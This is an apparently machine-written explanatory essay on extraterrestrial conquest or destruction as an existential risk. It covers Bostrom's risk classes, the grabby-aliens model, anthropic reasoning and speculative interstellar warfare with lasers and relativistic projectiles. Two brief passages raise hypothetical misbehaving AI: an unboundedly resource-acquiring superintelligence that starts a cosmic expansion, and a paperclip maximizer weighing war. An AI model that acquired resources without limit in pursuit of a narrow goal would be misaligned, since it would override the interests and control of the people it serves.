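# Destruction by an extraterrestrial civilization as an existential risk

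## What did Bostrom claim, and why did he call it a whimper?

Destruction by an extraterrestrial civilization is a hypothetical catastrophe in which intelligent beings from elsewhere conquer humanity or its descendants, or wipe them out, deliberately or by accident. Nobody has observed such beings, so arguments about them draw on philosophy, cosmology and known physics. The catastrophe is studied as an existential risk, a threat to humanity's whole future.

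The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced the term "existential risk" for a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the study of existential risk, call this perhaps the most canonical definition and date the field from Bostrom's paper. The definition covers successors of the human species as well as humans, and it includes outcomes that leave survivors whose prospects are drastically and permanently reduced.

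Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes, with names that echo T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

- A bang is a relatively sudden extinction, by accident or by a deliberate act. A terrorist who releases an engineered virus might cause one.
- A crunch leaves humanity alive but unable ever to become "posthuman", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater abilities and longer lives. Civilization might collapse, for instance, after using up the fuels and ores that anyone would need to rebuild it.
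- A shriek is a posthuman future that realizes only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. His example is a human mind, copied into a computer, that enhances itself beyond all rivals and imposes its own preferences.
- A whimper begins with a posthuman civilization, which then evolves "gradually but irrevocably" until almost nothing that we value is left. Relentless economic competition could have this effect.

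The philosopher John Leslie had already put hostile aliens on such a list in his book *The End of the World*. Ronald Bracewell reproduced the list in his review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996). "Annihilation by extraterrestrials" comes directly after an all-destroying phase transition, under the odd heading of man-made disasters. Bostrom, who knew Leslie's book, grouped these two dangers together and placed them after humanity has spread among the galaxies.

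### The premises

Bostrom discusses this risk in two short paragraphs under the heading "Killed by an extraterrestrial civilization". He supposes that humanity survives its early dangers, grows into an intergalactic civilization, and one day "in the distant future" meets aliens. If the aliens are hostile and "for some unknown reason" have significantly better technology than humanity has by then, they "may begin the process of conquering us".

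Each step presupposes the steps before it, so the probability of the whole is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(conquest) = P(humanity becomes intergalactic) × P(it meets aliens, given that) × P(they are hostile, given a meeting) × P(they are far ahead, given a hostile meeting) × P(they succeed, given all of these).

Bostrom gave no figure for any of the factors. If each were one half, their product would be about 3 percent. He wrote that his two main whimpers "appear to have significant probability", and a few paragraphs later that a meeting any time soon is very unlikely. These remarks are compatible, since a whimper need not happen soon, but they give almost no indication of how large the risk is.

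The premise about technology is odd, and the words "for some unknown reason" suggest that Bostrom saw the difficulty. He later proposed a "Technological Completion Conjecture" in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which holds that a civilization will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give it, as long as research does not effectively cease. If that is right, two civilizations that have both done research for millions of years should both be near the maximum level of technology, and a head start of a billion years would make little difference. A large gap would then need a special cause. Humanity might have stopped its research early. Bostrom also allowed that some technology might be so hard to develop that even an indefinitely long effort usually fails, in which case the aliens might have been lucky enough to succeed.

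Bostrom's heading refers to killing, but the paragraph beneath it refers to "conquest or destruction". Conquerors may leave their subjects alive, and humanity under permanent foreign rule would have lost most of its potential, which is enough for an existential catastrophe by his definition. It is therefore fair to read the passage as including subjugation, though he did not use the word.

### Destruction by accident

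In Bostrom's other scenario, aliens might destroy us without conquest, by triggering a hypothetical process called vacuum decay in their high-energy physics experiments. Empty space may be metastable rather than in its lowest possible energy state, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. A violent enough event could push a tiny region into a lower energy state. That region would grow as a bubble at nearly the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path.

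Bostrom thought it seemed impossible, on the best theories of the time, for a particle accelerator to do this. He added that cosmic rays already collide at energy densities far above those in present-day accelerators. This is a good argument that human accelerators are safe, but it doesn't apply to alien experiments that go beyond anything in nature.

Accidental destruction requires much less than conquest does. The aliens need not be hostile or better equipped than humanity at the time of the disaster, and the two civilizations need never meet. Near the end of the same paper, Bostrom remarked that the front of such a bubble, set off in a remote galaxy a billion years ago, could reach us at any moment. Nobody would see it coming, because the light from the objects it destroys would arrive with it, as the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom explained in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*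 (2005).

### Why size makes it slow

Bostrom calls this a whimper because the destruction would be so slow. By the time of the encounter, humanity would occupy an enormous volume, and no attack could cross it faster than light. An attacker crossing a domain 100 million light-years wide from one side to the other would need at least 100 million years, more than three hundred times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. At half the speed of light, it would need 200 million. An attack from every side at once, or a bubble expanding from the center, would take half as long. The expansion of space changes these figures only slightly at such distances.

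The same formula gives no protection to a small target. Light crosses the diameter of the Earth in about a twenty-fifth of a second.

The civilization as a whole dies slowly, though any single planet may die in a moment. Distant planets would have far more time to prepare for conquest than for vacuum decay. News of an attack travels at the speed of light, c, so over a distance L it arrives L/v − L/c before attackers moving at speed v. Across 100 million light-years, attackers moving at 90 percent of c give about 11 million years of warning, and attackers at half of c give 100 million. A vacuum decay bubble moving at almost exactly c gives practically none. Bostrom counted both as whimpers because both take long to finish, but only in a conquest would most of the victims live through a decline.

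### Does it fit the definition?

Destruction by an extraterrestrial civilization only partly fits Bostrom's definition of a whimper. The loss is gradual and irrevocable, as the definition requires. But it must also come from the direction in which the posthuman civilization "evolves", and this civilization may have evolved admirably until another one attacked it. The scenario fits if we read "evolves" loosely, as "has a history that leads to". Beard and Torres describe the four classes as a sorting of risks by outcome, and by outcome alone the scenario is a whimper, though its cause has nothing in common with that of the other main whimper.

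That other whimper is the erosion of human values by competition, which Bostrom (2004) examined at length in *The Future of Human Evolution*. Minds that run on computers can copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them could act very fast. Minds that devoted everything to growth would increasingly displace those that kept some resources for things like friendship, art and play. In one of his two scenarios, minds hand over more and more of their functions to specialized modules, until no one in a rich and intricate society is conscious. In the other, minds remain conscious but do nothing except dull, unending work. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that a race to colonize space could work the same way, because it favors replicators that use up whatever they reach to launch more probes. All of these processes arise within a civilization, and they fit the definition of a whimper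 exactly.

By Bostrom's reasoning, aliens could also bring about the evolutionary whimper without attacking anyone, though he did not draw this conclusion himself. He thought that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could hold the competition behind this whimper in check, for example by taxing the pure growers and subsidizing everyone else. A singleton can do this because it has no outside competitors, but an alien neighbor would be one. If that neighbor put all its resources into growth or arms, humanity might have to follow or fall behind, and might begin to give up what it values as soon as it foresaw the contest.

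An alien attack on the Earth today would be a bang by Bostrom's definition, because it would be a sudden disaster resulting from a deliberate act. But he did not include it among his eleven bangs, or among the hazards, such as supernovae and solar flares, that he named as too unlikely to list. He presumably left it out because he considered an early encounter very improbable. Three years later, Tegmark and Bostrom did include "annihilation by a hostile space-colonizing robot race" among the catastrophes that might strike the Earth from outside, though at the more speculative end of their list.

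### The classification of 2013

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) replaced the categories of bangs and whimpers with classes based on technological maturity. A civilization is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. It need not have built every possible device, as long as it could do so easily and quickly if it chose. The right-hand column below gives approximate equivalents in the older scheme.

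| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunch |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed | Shriek, and the evolutionary whimper |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them permanently | The alien whimper |

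The two old whimpers now belong to separate categories. Destructive competition and colonization races come under flawed realization, because the flaw that will end the good outcome is already present when humanity reaches maturity. Conquest by aliens comes under subsequent ruination, because the trouble arrives after a sound start. This classification avoids the awkwardness of saying that humanity "evolves" toward a loss that someone else inflicts. It also makes the speed of the destruction irrelevant. A mature civilization that still lived around one star could perish in an afternoon, and that would also be subsequent ruination, while an attack before maturity would count as human extinction.

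Bostrom wrote that the main source of subsequent ruination "might well be an encounter with intelligent external adversaries", such as extraterrestrials or simulators (beings who might be running our world as a computer program). He thought the overall probability of subsequent ruination might be low, perhaps extremely low if humanity gets the initial setup right, so even its main source could pose a very small risk.

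Humanity could also lose a great deal to aliens without being ruined. In a note to the same paper, Bostrom observed that extraterrestrial opposition might hinder our cosmic expansion, so humanity would reach the limit of its resources sooner. Whether a smaller share of the universe counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much smaller it is, and on whether we measure humanity's potential against a universe without aliens or the actual one.

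### Three reasons for thinking ruination improbable

Bostrom gave three reasons why a mature civilization should be fairly safe. He stated them for dangers in general, and they are somewhat weaker when the danger is intelligent.

One is that humanity will by then have many self-sustaining colonies in space, so a disaster on a single planet cannot wipe it out. This protects very well against accidents. If each of twenty colonies independently had an even chance of perishing in some period, the chance of losing all twenty would be about one in a million. The calculation fails for an enemy trying to destroy every colony, because the losses are no longer independent, and for vacuum decay, which destroys everything in its path. Dispersal would still delay an invader, but a newly mature civilization has hardly dispersed. Bostrom pointed out that it begins with a planet and perhaps some of its surroundings,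 and that it would need billions of years to reach even 1 percent of the resources it could eventually obtain.

Another argument is that after maturity few dangerous technologies remain to be discovered. Bostrom had in mind the danger that humanity discovers something lethal, but a hostile neighbor can do harm with long-understood weapons. Still, the argument partly works better against aliens than he claimed. If humanity is already near the limit of what technology can do, aliens can't have much better technology, which was the strangest premise of his 2002 account. They might still have more matter and energy, and they might have armed while humanity had not.

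The last reason is that a mature civilization would be superintelligent, or would have superintelligent advisers, and so could foresee dangers and plan against them. This would help against an asteroid, which does not change course in response to a plan to deflect it. But a mature adversary would have equally good advisers planning against humanity's plans, so only an advantage in foresight over the adversary would count. Bostrom granted that foresight is useless when no effective action is available. Vacuum decay may be such a case, since no one has proposed a way to stop the bubble. Foresight would help against conquest only if a defender who saw the attack coming could respond effectively without sacrificing too much.

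## When, if ever, would humanity meet an expanding civilization?

Bostrom judged an early meeting very unlikely because of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy with billions of old stars. Distance alone does not explain their apparent absence, because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across and ships moving at 1 percent of the speed of light could cross it in 10 million years, roughly a thousandth of its age.

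Bostrom inferred that a "Great Filter", a term he took from Hanson, stands somewhere between a lifeless planet and a civilization that visibly colonizes space. In *Where are they* he later described it as a "probability barrier" consisting of one or more highly improbable steps. An early meeting is not likely wherever the filter lies. If it is in our past, for example at the origin of life, there are few aliens to meet. If it is ahead of us, most civilizations at our stage perish or stall before they spread through space, and humanity probably will too.

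In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) considered what our failure to detect aliens implies about which kinds might exist. A civilization that expanded rapidly and lasted should have filled the galaxy by now, and we would already have seen it. Perhaps rapid growth ends in ecological collapse, while civilizations that expand slowly are numerous but have not reached us yet. Baum and colleagues also allowed that aliens might be all around us and hiding, in which case contact could come at any time.

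If fast-expanding civilizations would already be visible, the most threatening kind of neighbor probably does not exist. But this inference holds only if a fast expander is visible for a long time before it arrives, which is doubtful on the scale of the whole universe.

### Hard steps and an early start

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilizations, which expand steadily, visibly change the space they control, keep new civilizations from arising there, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. All other civilizations count as quiet. The model assumes only that a few civilizations want to expand, since those few would end up with most of the space. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) points out that expansion might start by accident,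 if a carelessly designed superintelligent AI set out to acquire resources without limit.

The model starts from an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Suppose that evolution must pass n hard steps to produce a technological species. Step i has a small constant chance of happening in any given year, and its average waiting time aᵢ is much longer than the time T for which the planet stays habitable. The chance that all n steps happen in time is then approximately

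P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ).

The waiting times are unknown, but they cancel when we compare planets that differ only in T. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce advanced life, and one that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely.

Humanity seems to have appeared early. About 95 percent of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long. If their planets can support life, most advanced life should appear on them in the far future. Hanson and colleagues calculated that, with six hard steps, humanity would be among the first 11 percent of arrivals even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets stay habitable for over a trillion years, humanity would be among the first 1 percent.

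Grabby civilizations would explain why humanity appears to have arisen early. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilization can arise on an untouched planet, so the many civilizations that would otherwise have arisen later never do. Humanity's date is then typical of the civilizations that do arise.

### Three parameters

The model has only three free parameters, and a different observation fixes each of them.

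| Parameter | Observation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power n, roughly the number of hard steps | Timing of events in the Earth's history | 3 to 12, with 6 as a middle value |
| Rate at which grabby civilizations arise | Humanity's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang | About one origin per million galaxies |
| Speed of expansion | No large alien regions in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

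The number of hard steps, n, can be estimated from their timing. If all the steps happen to succeed within the available time T, each takes T/(n + 1) on average, however difficult it is, and the time left over at the end has the same average. The Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, and the roughly 1.1 billion that remain suggest four steps. But life appeared within about the first 0.4 billion years, which suggests twelve. The evidence is thin, and a middle value of six is a compromise.

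To estimate the rate, Hanson and colleagues treat the present as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations begin. They argue this is legitimate even if humanity never becomes grabby. Similarly, a traveler on a strange planet who can tell that a jump would carry them 1.3 meters can infer something about its gravity without jumping.

### Why the sky could be empty

The faster a civilization expands, the sooner its frontier reaches us after its first light does. If it starts a billion light-years away, we can see it coming for 9 billion years at 10% of the speed of light, 1 billion years at 50%, and 111 million years at 90%.

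A grabby civilization that expands very fast has already taken most of the places from which it could be seen. Light from such civilizations has not yet reached most of the observers who still have a planet of their own. Our sky could therefore look empty even if grabby civilizations hold a third to a half of the universe today, as the model predicts. This answers the argument from detection in Baum and colleagues, at least for fast expanders in other galaxies.

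If fast expansion is the reason we see no expanding civilizations, the commonly quoted figure of half the speed of light is better read as a minimum. Hanson and colleagues found that seeing nothing becomes the more likely outcome only when the expansion speed is within about 25 percent of the speed of light. In their scenario with n = 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, more than three-quarters of new grabby civilizations can already see another one, usually as a region that looks much larger than the full Moon.

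The extreme case is a civilization that sets off vacuum decay, which the model also covers.

### How long until a meeting?

Hanson and colleagues estimate that our descendants, if they expand, would meet a grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. With n = 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the simulated cases falls between 0.5 and 2.2 billion years. With n = 12 and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, it falls between 0.2 and 0.9 billion years.

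A simple example shows where such numbers come from. Suppose that humanity and another civilization start expanding at the same time, a billion light-years apart, each at half the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of space, they meet after a billion years. Settlers on either frontier first see the other civilization after about 670 million years, which leaves them 330 million years to prepare. When they meet, each domain is a billion light-years across, and an invader moving at half the speed of light would need another 2 billion years to cross it. If humanity stayed on Earth instead, the other civilization would arrive after 2 billion years.

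These figures agree well with Bostrom's picture of an intergalactic humanity that meets aliens in the distant future. The model does not predict whether the civilizations would then fight or settle on a border.

### Quiet civilizations and humanity's own chances

Humanity might meet a quiet civilization much sooner if there were one nearby. Hanson and colleagues assume that grabby civilizations grow out of quiet ones, and they call the number of quiet civilizations for each grabby one R. A typical quiet civilization then has a chance of 1/R of becoming grabby. For n = 6, R must exceed 10,000 before we should expect even one other civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy. To expect one that is active there now, R must exceed 10 million, if quiet civilizations last a million years on average. (These figures assume expansion at the speed of light. At half that speed they are four to eight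 times smaller.)

If humanity is typical, finding other civilizations in the galaxy would therefore suggest that humanity is less likely to expand. Someone who gives humanity a 10 percent chance of expanding is assuming that R is about 10, and should expect an average of only about 0.001 (10/10,000) other civilizations in the galaxy's whole past. Someone who expects another civilization there now should put humanity's chance of expanding below about one in a million, even using the more generous figures for slower expansion. Bostrom's scenario requires humanity to become intergalactic first, so a galaxy full of quiet aliens would make it less probable.

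### Doubts about hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) challenge the biological premise in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They examined the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are fairly evenly spaced, an average of 0.84 billion years apart, as the model predicts. But Mills and colleagues argue that an event can be unique without being improbable. If the early Earth could not yet support complex cells or animals, neither could evolve until slow geological change made conditions suitable, and each may then have evolved quickly.

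Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. But if they are right, the chance of advanced life does not rise as a high power of time. There is then much less reason to think humanity is early, and little need for a deadline to explain why.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) avoids the dispute by leaving out hard steps. In its model, every galaxy has the same small, constant chance per year, λ, of launching a self-spreading process, such as a wave of self-copying probes, that makes the regions it reaches unable to produce observers like us. The fraction of the universe overrun by now is 1 − e^(−kλ), where k depends on the speed of the wave and on when the first launches could occur. If launches became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and one galaxy in a million had launched a wave, waves moving at a tenth of the speed of light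 would have overrun half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

So the universe is easy to fill, with or without hard steps. But Kipping's calculation does not show that anyone has begun to fill it, because the calculation is equally compatible with a universe in which λ is practically zero and humanity is alone.

### Reasoning from our own existence

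Whether we should expect to meet an expanding civilization depends heavily on how we treat our own existence as evidence, and philosophers have not agreed on a rule. One proposed rule, the *self-sampling assumption*, is to reason as if we were randomly chosen from some class of observers who actually exist. Another, the *self-indication assumption*, is to also favor hypotheses that imply more observers in our situation.

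*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, applied both rules to an extended version of the model. Under self-indication, many grabby civilizations almost certainly lie within our future light cone, the region that a signal from Earth could ever reach. Under self-sampling, there is about an 85 percent chance that this region contains none, in which case humanity would never meet one. The difference comes largely from red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that live longest. If their planets are uninhabitable, humanity is not early, and self-sampling gives no reason to believe in a deadline. If someone is certain that those planets can support advanced life, even self-sampling makes grabby civilizations likely.

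Neither rule supports an early meeting. In a scenario that fits the evidence especially well under both rules, the Center on Long-Term Risk estimated about a one in twenty million chance that light from any grabby civilization will reach Earth in the next hundred years.

In *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, Barta (2023) argues that self-sampling counts against the model. If grabby civilizations fill the universe with observers, a randomly chosen observer should expect to live in one. We do not, so the model makes our position as surprising as the earliness it was meant to explain. Hanson and colleagues can reply that they compare humanity only with civilizations that arose independently and are not yet grabby. Barta considers this arbitrary, since we could equally well exclude civilizations around red dwarfs, and then our date would not be puzzling. Another reply is that grabby civilizations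 contain only unconscious machines, which Barta finds possible but unattractive.

Barta's objection seriously weakens the argument from earliness, because that argument depends on the choice of a comparison class. The objection is less convincing as a case against grabby aliens, because the same reasoning would count against any populous future, including one in which humanity spreads through space.

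Self-indication has an unwelcome consequence of its own. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, let γ stand for the rate at which civilizations like ours arise, q for the chance that one of them goes on to expand, and v for the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light. The number of observers who find themselves in unoccupied space today is then proportional to

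γ × e^(−γqv³s),

where s is a constant that depends on cosmic history. The first factor counts the civilizations that would arise in empty space, and the second is the fraction of space still empty. Since γ is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, Olson and Ord average over it, and the result is proportional to 1/(qv³). Self-indication therefore favors slow expansion and a low chance of expanding at all, because both leave more room for civilizations like ours.

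The effect strongly favors lower expansion speeds. Someone who began evenly divided between 0.1 and 0.9 of the speed of light would end up 99.9 percent sure of the lower speed. A perfect survey of the sky that found nobody would restore the original even odds. On this approach, an empty sky therefore gives no net reason to believe in fast expansion, whereas Hanson and colleagues take it as a positive reason to do so.

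If self-indication is the right rule, someone evenly divided between a 50 percent and a 5 percent chance that humanity will expand should move to odds of ten to one for the lower figure. Only humanity's actual expansion, not a survey, would reverse that change. The rule therefore makes neighbors more likely but also makes humanity less likely to survive long enough to meet them.

### Could the expansion be quiet?

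All inferences from the empty sky assume that expansion is visible. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that civilizations with capable AI and automated industry in space would send out small probes, archives and robotic workshops as insurance, without rebuilding whole galaxies. A ten-kilogram probe moving at 1 percent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, a trivial amount for such a civilization. We could easily overlook such an expansion from a distance.

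Hanson and colleagues had allowed for something similar. If grabby regions differ only subtly from the rest of space, we can no longer infer from the empty sky how fast they grow, and astronomers might look for faint circular borders between them. Slower expansion would also be easier to reconcile with Olson and Ord's calculation.

However, quiet expansion does not make a nearby civilization probable. Ivliev concludes that probably no old civilization with this technology ever arose close enough to reach us, since even quiet probes should have left traces in the Solar System or around the nearest stars. A civilization that uses few resources and leaves living planets alone also does not set the deadline that the grabby model needs. Ivliev's proposal mainly weakens the inference that other galaxies have no expanding civilizations because we see none there.

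### Losing space without a fight

Neighboring civilizations could deprive humanity of much of its future even if they never attacked. Olson analyzed the geometry of two civilizations that expand at the same speed and keep whichever galaxies they reach first. The expansion of the universe limits how far either can ever travel, and the one that starts first takes much of the space the other could otherwise reach.

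Suppose that humanity begins to expand today, just as it sees another civilization start to expand 3 billion light-years away. Because that light took billions of years to arrive, the other civilization has a head start of billions of years. If both expand at half the speed of light, then by Olson's formula, humanity gets about 35 percent of the volume it could have occupied alone. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, it gets about 6 percent. Above roughly three-quarters of the speed of light, faster expansion reduces even the absolute volume that humanity can occupy, because it helps the civilization with the head start more.

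A more distant neighbor would leave humanity with surprisingly little extra room. Over a wide range of expansion speeds, humanity's final volume differs by less than a factor of two between a neighbor just outside our supercluster and one 8 billion light-years away. Two neighbors could enclose humanity completely, so that it would eventually reach a foreign border in every direction. If both were 3 billion light-years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, this would happen at expansion speeds above about 76 percent of the speed of light.

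## Could one mature civilization conquer another?

Bostrom's scenario requires aliens with far better technology, but two old neighboring civilizations would probably have about equal technology. Robin Hanson (2022), in *An Alien War Nightmare*, guessed that a grabby civilization comes close to the limit of possible technology within a few million years, long before it is likely to meet another. An attacker would then need some other advantage, such as more available matter and energy, better organization, or the chance to strike before its victim had prepared.

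### Massing at the border

In Hanson's scenario, the side with more military resources near the point of conflict should win there, because beams fired from far away rarely hit anything that moves unpredictably. A civilization that can tax its interior and ship the proceeds to the border could build up a force that its neighbor can't match. The outcome might be so obvious that the weaker side surrenders or flees without a battle, leaving the attacker to move on with its force intact.

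The scenario depends on five conditions:

- Civilizations plan as wholes over very long periods.
- They can move military resources quickly and cheaply, but can't easily convert them back to civilian use.
- Defense does not have too large an advantage over attack.
- Governments are strong enough to tax the interior and send the proceeds to the border.
- Governments are too weak to stop their own side from fleeing or surrendering when a much larger force appears.

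The last two conditions are hard to combine in one civilization, since a government that can collect taxes for a billion years can probably also hold a garrison together. They are easier to combine if the attacker has the strong government and the victim has the weak one.

Moving the resources is the hardest part. Colonists can send a tiny seed that grows from local materials, but an army has to bring its mass with it. At 2 percent of the speed of light, a mass carries kinetic energy equal to 0.02 percent of its rest energy (the mc² of Einstein's formula). At half the speed of light, it is 15 percent, about twenty times what fusing the same mass of hydrogen would release. Hanson therefore suggested that moving mass much faster than 2 percent of the speed of light might use up an absurd amount of energy, unless the receiving end could recover it.

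Hanson allowed roughly 100 billion years before cosmic expansion separates the galaxy clusters for good. If the expansion itself is ignored, a front advancing at 2 percent of the speed of light would cover 2 billion light-years in that time, enough to overrun a typical grabby civilization. Expansion cuts this to about 330 million light-years, measured in today's distances, if the front always moves at 2 percent of the speed of light relative to the galaxies around it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hanson put the separation nearer 150 billion years away, but the later date makes little difference because the front covers about 95 percent of the 330 million light-years in the first 50 billion years.

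One attacker could therefore take about a third of the width of a domain a billion light-years across. Attackers on every side could take all but a core with about 4 percent of the domain's volume.

A shipment from 100 million light-years inland would take about 5 billion years to reach the border, which is slow but leaves plenty of time for a war. A reader commenting on the post at Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, therefore overstated the problem by objecting that moving resources across any large part of a civilization takes too long to be worthwhile. But the expansion of the universe limits supplies just as it limits conquest, so nothing more than about 330 million light-years from the border could ever reach it at that speed.

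Even if nobody attacks, the fear of attack could be ruinous. Civilizations would have to decide how heavily to arm long before they knew anything about their neighbors. If two well-armed civilizations then met, most of their military spending would be wasted, and Hanson thought this waste might consume the vast majority of available resources. Alliances add to the fear because, where three civilizations meet, two can combine against the third. Each therefore has a reason to seem similar to the others.

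### Lasers

Hanson's condition about defense may well be false. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argued that attacking another galaxy takes far more resources than defending one. He imagined two equal AI civilizations in the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years apart, each able to use its whole galaxy's energy. He assumed known physics and warned that he is not a physicist. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, presented the argument to a wider audience in 2026.

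A laser beam arrives without warning because no signal can outrun light. Millidge and Wiblin suppose that the attacker has surrounded its stars with Dyson spheres, which are swarms of solar collectors, and can focus 10³⁵ watts on one planet. Breaking the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would need about a millisecond. Wiblin's figure of a few microseconds is mistaken. One star like the Sun could supply the 10³² joules in about three days.

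Focusing such a beam is difficult. Light of wavelength λ from a mirror of width D spreads over a distance L to a width of roughly λL/D. To focus visible light from Andromeda on a spot the size of the Earth, the mirror, or an array of mirrors acting as one, must be about a million kilometers wide, nearly the width of the Sun. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge, makes the difficulty of focusing its main objection, though its own figure for the mirror is thousands of times too large. But a poorly focused beam could still destroy a planet. Mirrors only 1,000 kilometers wide would spread the beam over more than 10 million kilometers, but if they could somehow carry 10³⁵ watts, the Earth would break apart in less than two hours.

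Habitats can evade the beam by changing course at random. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. The attacker can predict how stars and planets will move over those 5 million years, but not where such habitats will go. A habitat that changes its speed by 100 meters per second, which is easy for an ordinary rocket, could end up anywhere within about 1.7 light-years of its expected position. If the attacker widened the beam to cover that area, the habitat would receive about a tenth as much light as the Earth gets from the Sun.

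Millidge therefore recommends that a cautious civilization take its stars apart and spread the hydrogen among billions of moving habitats. According to the critique, the habitats would give off as much waste heat as before. This heat would make the civilization easy to see but no easier to hit from another galaxy, because the attacker would still be aiming at positions millions of years out of date.

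### Relativistic kill vehicles

To hit moving targets, an attacker needs a weapon that can steer. A relativistic kill vehicle is a guided projectile that destroys its target by striking it at a large fraction of the speed of light. At 90 percent of light speed, each metric ton of the projectile carries as much energy as 28 gigatons of TNT. That is more than four times the energy of the world's nuclear arsenal, as estimated in *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013).

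Because the projectile is slower than light, the defender may see it coming. If it leaves Andromeda at 90 percent of the speed of light and the defender sees the launch, the warning time is about 280,000 years. At 99 percent it falls to 25,000 years. A defender who first sees the faster projectile 1,000 light-years away has only ten years of warning.

The defender only has to push the projectile off course and disable its steering, not destroy it. According to the anonymous critique, this is harder than it sounds. If a million-ton projectile is one light-hour from its target, a laser must give it a sideways speed of 25 meters per second to make it miss by 100 kilometers, which takes about 10²⁰ joules. But the projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, so even by the critique's figures, the defender uses about a millionth of the energy the attacker used.

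Timing is a more serious problem. By the time light from a projectile one light-hour away reaches the target, impact is less than seven minutes off. The defender therefore needs outposts far out along the approach, where a small push is enough to make the projectile miss. A year before impact, changing its velocity by 3 millimeters per second would be enough. The attacker can respond with random course changes, decoys and swarms of smaller projectiles, but each projectile carries limited fuel.

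Dust is a danger to anything moving near the speed of light. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the far future, told 80,000 Hours that above a certain speed no shield of ordinary matter can survive, because the impact energy far exceeds the strength of chemical bonds. At 90 percent of the speed of light, a one-milligram grain hits with the energy of about 28 tons of TNT. Wiblin suggests that defenders could scatter dust along the likely approaches, which would also make incoming projectiles easier to see.

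### Invasion fleets and self-copying probes

An invader who wants to take territory must stop on arrival. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted Millidge's discussion of this problem in *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). The ships must carry fuel for braking, and the burn would last thousands of years and point a bright exhaust straight at the defender. A magnetic sail would save the fuel, but its drag would also give off radiation.

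The fuel requirement rises steeply with speed. With exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, a ship slowing down from 90 percent of light speed must start braking with about 2.5 million tons for every ton that arrives. A ship traveling at only 10 percent of light speed needs less than three tons, but takes 25 million years to cross from Andromeda. Whenever the fleet arrives, it faces an enemy with all of its industry close by.

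A better plan might be to send small probes that copy themselves from local materials, since only one has to get through. If its descendants doubled every century, they would number a trillion after 4,000 years. They could then build lasers inside the defender's galaxy, where their information would be thousands of years old rather than millions. A commenter at Overcoming Bias thought such seeds would fail in a settled system, just as new mold rarely takes hold on an orange that is already moldy. That is plausible while the defender's surveillance works, but a long bombardment might leave wreckage that nobody is watching, which is why Millidge's imagined attacker sends its probes last.

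### Would an attack pay?

Suppose that an attack uses C resources, succeeds with probability p, and leaves G resources to capture. An attacker interested only in resources expects to gain if pG is greater than C. Millidge expects C to be large and G small, because the war would destroy much of what the attacker wanted. If so, even a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy. But it would attack if it found a neighbor weak enough that pG exceeded C.

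Some attackers might value destruction for its own sake. In the 2023 interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg gave the example of a civilization that cares only about reducing suffering and believes its neighbors cause a great deal of it. It would want to deprive them of resources even if it gained none. Wiblin replied that such a war would be visible across the universe and might bring in other civilizations, and that negotiation might achieve the same end with fewer resources. But outside help would take millions of years to arrive, and Millidge concedes that an attacker willing to commit the resources could keep up a siege indefinitely.

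### Unequal or unprepared opponents

The anonymous critic calls Millidge's argument circular because it assumes equal opponents. That is too harsh, but the assumption matters a great deal. If defense takes a hundredth of the resources that attack does, an attacker with a thousand times the defender's resources can still win. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations arise about once per million galaxies, so each would eventually hold roughly a million. One might use the resources of thousands of galaxies to attack a single galaxy at the border.

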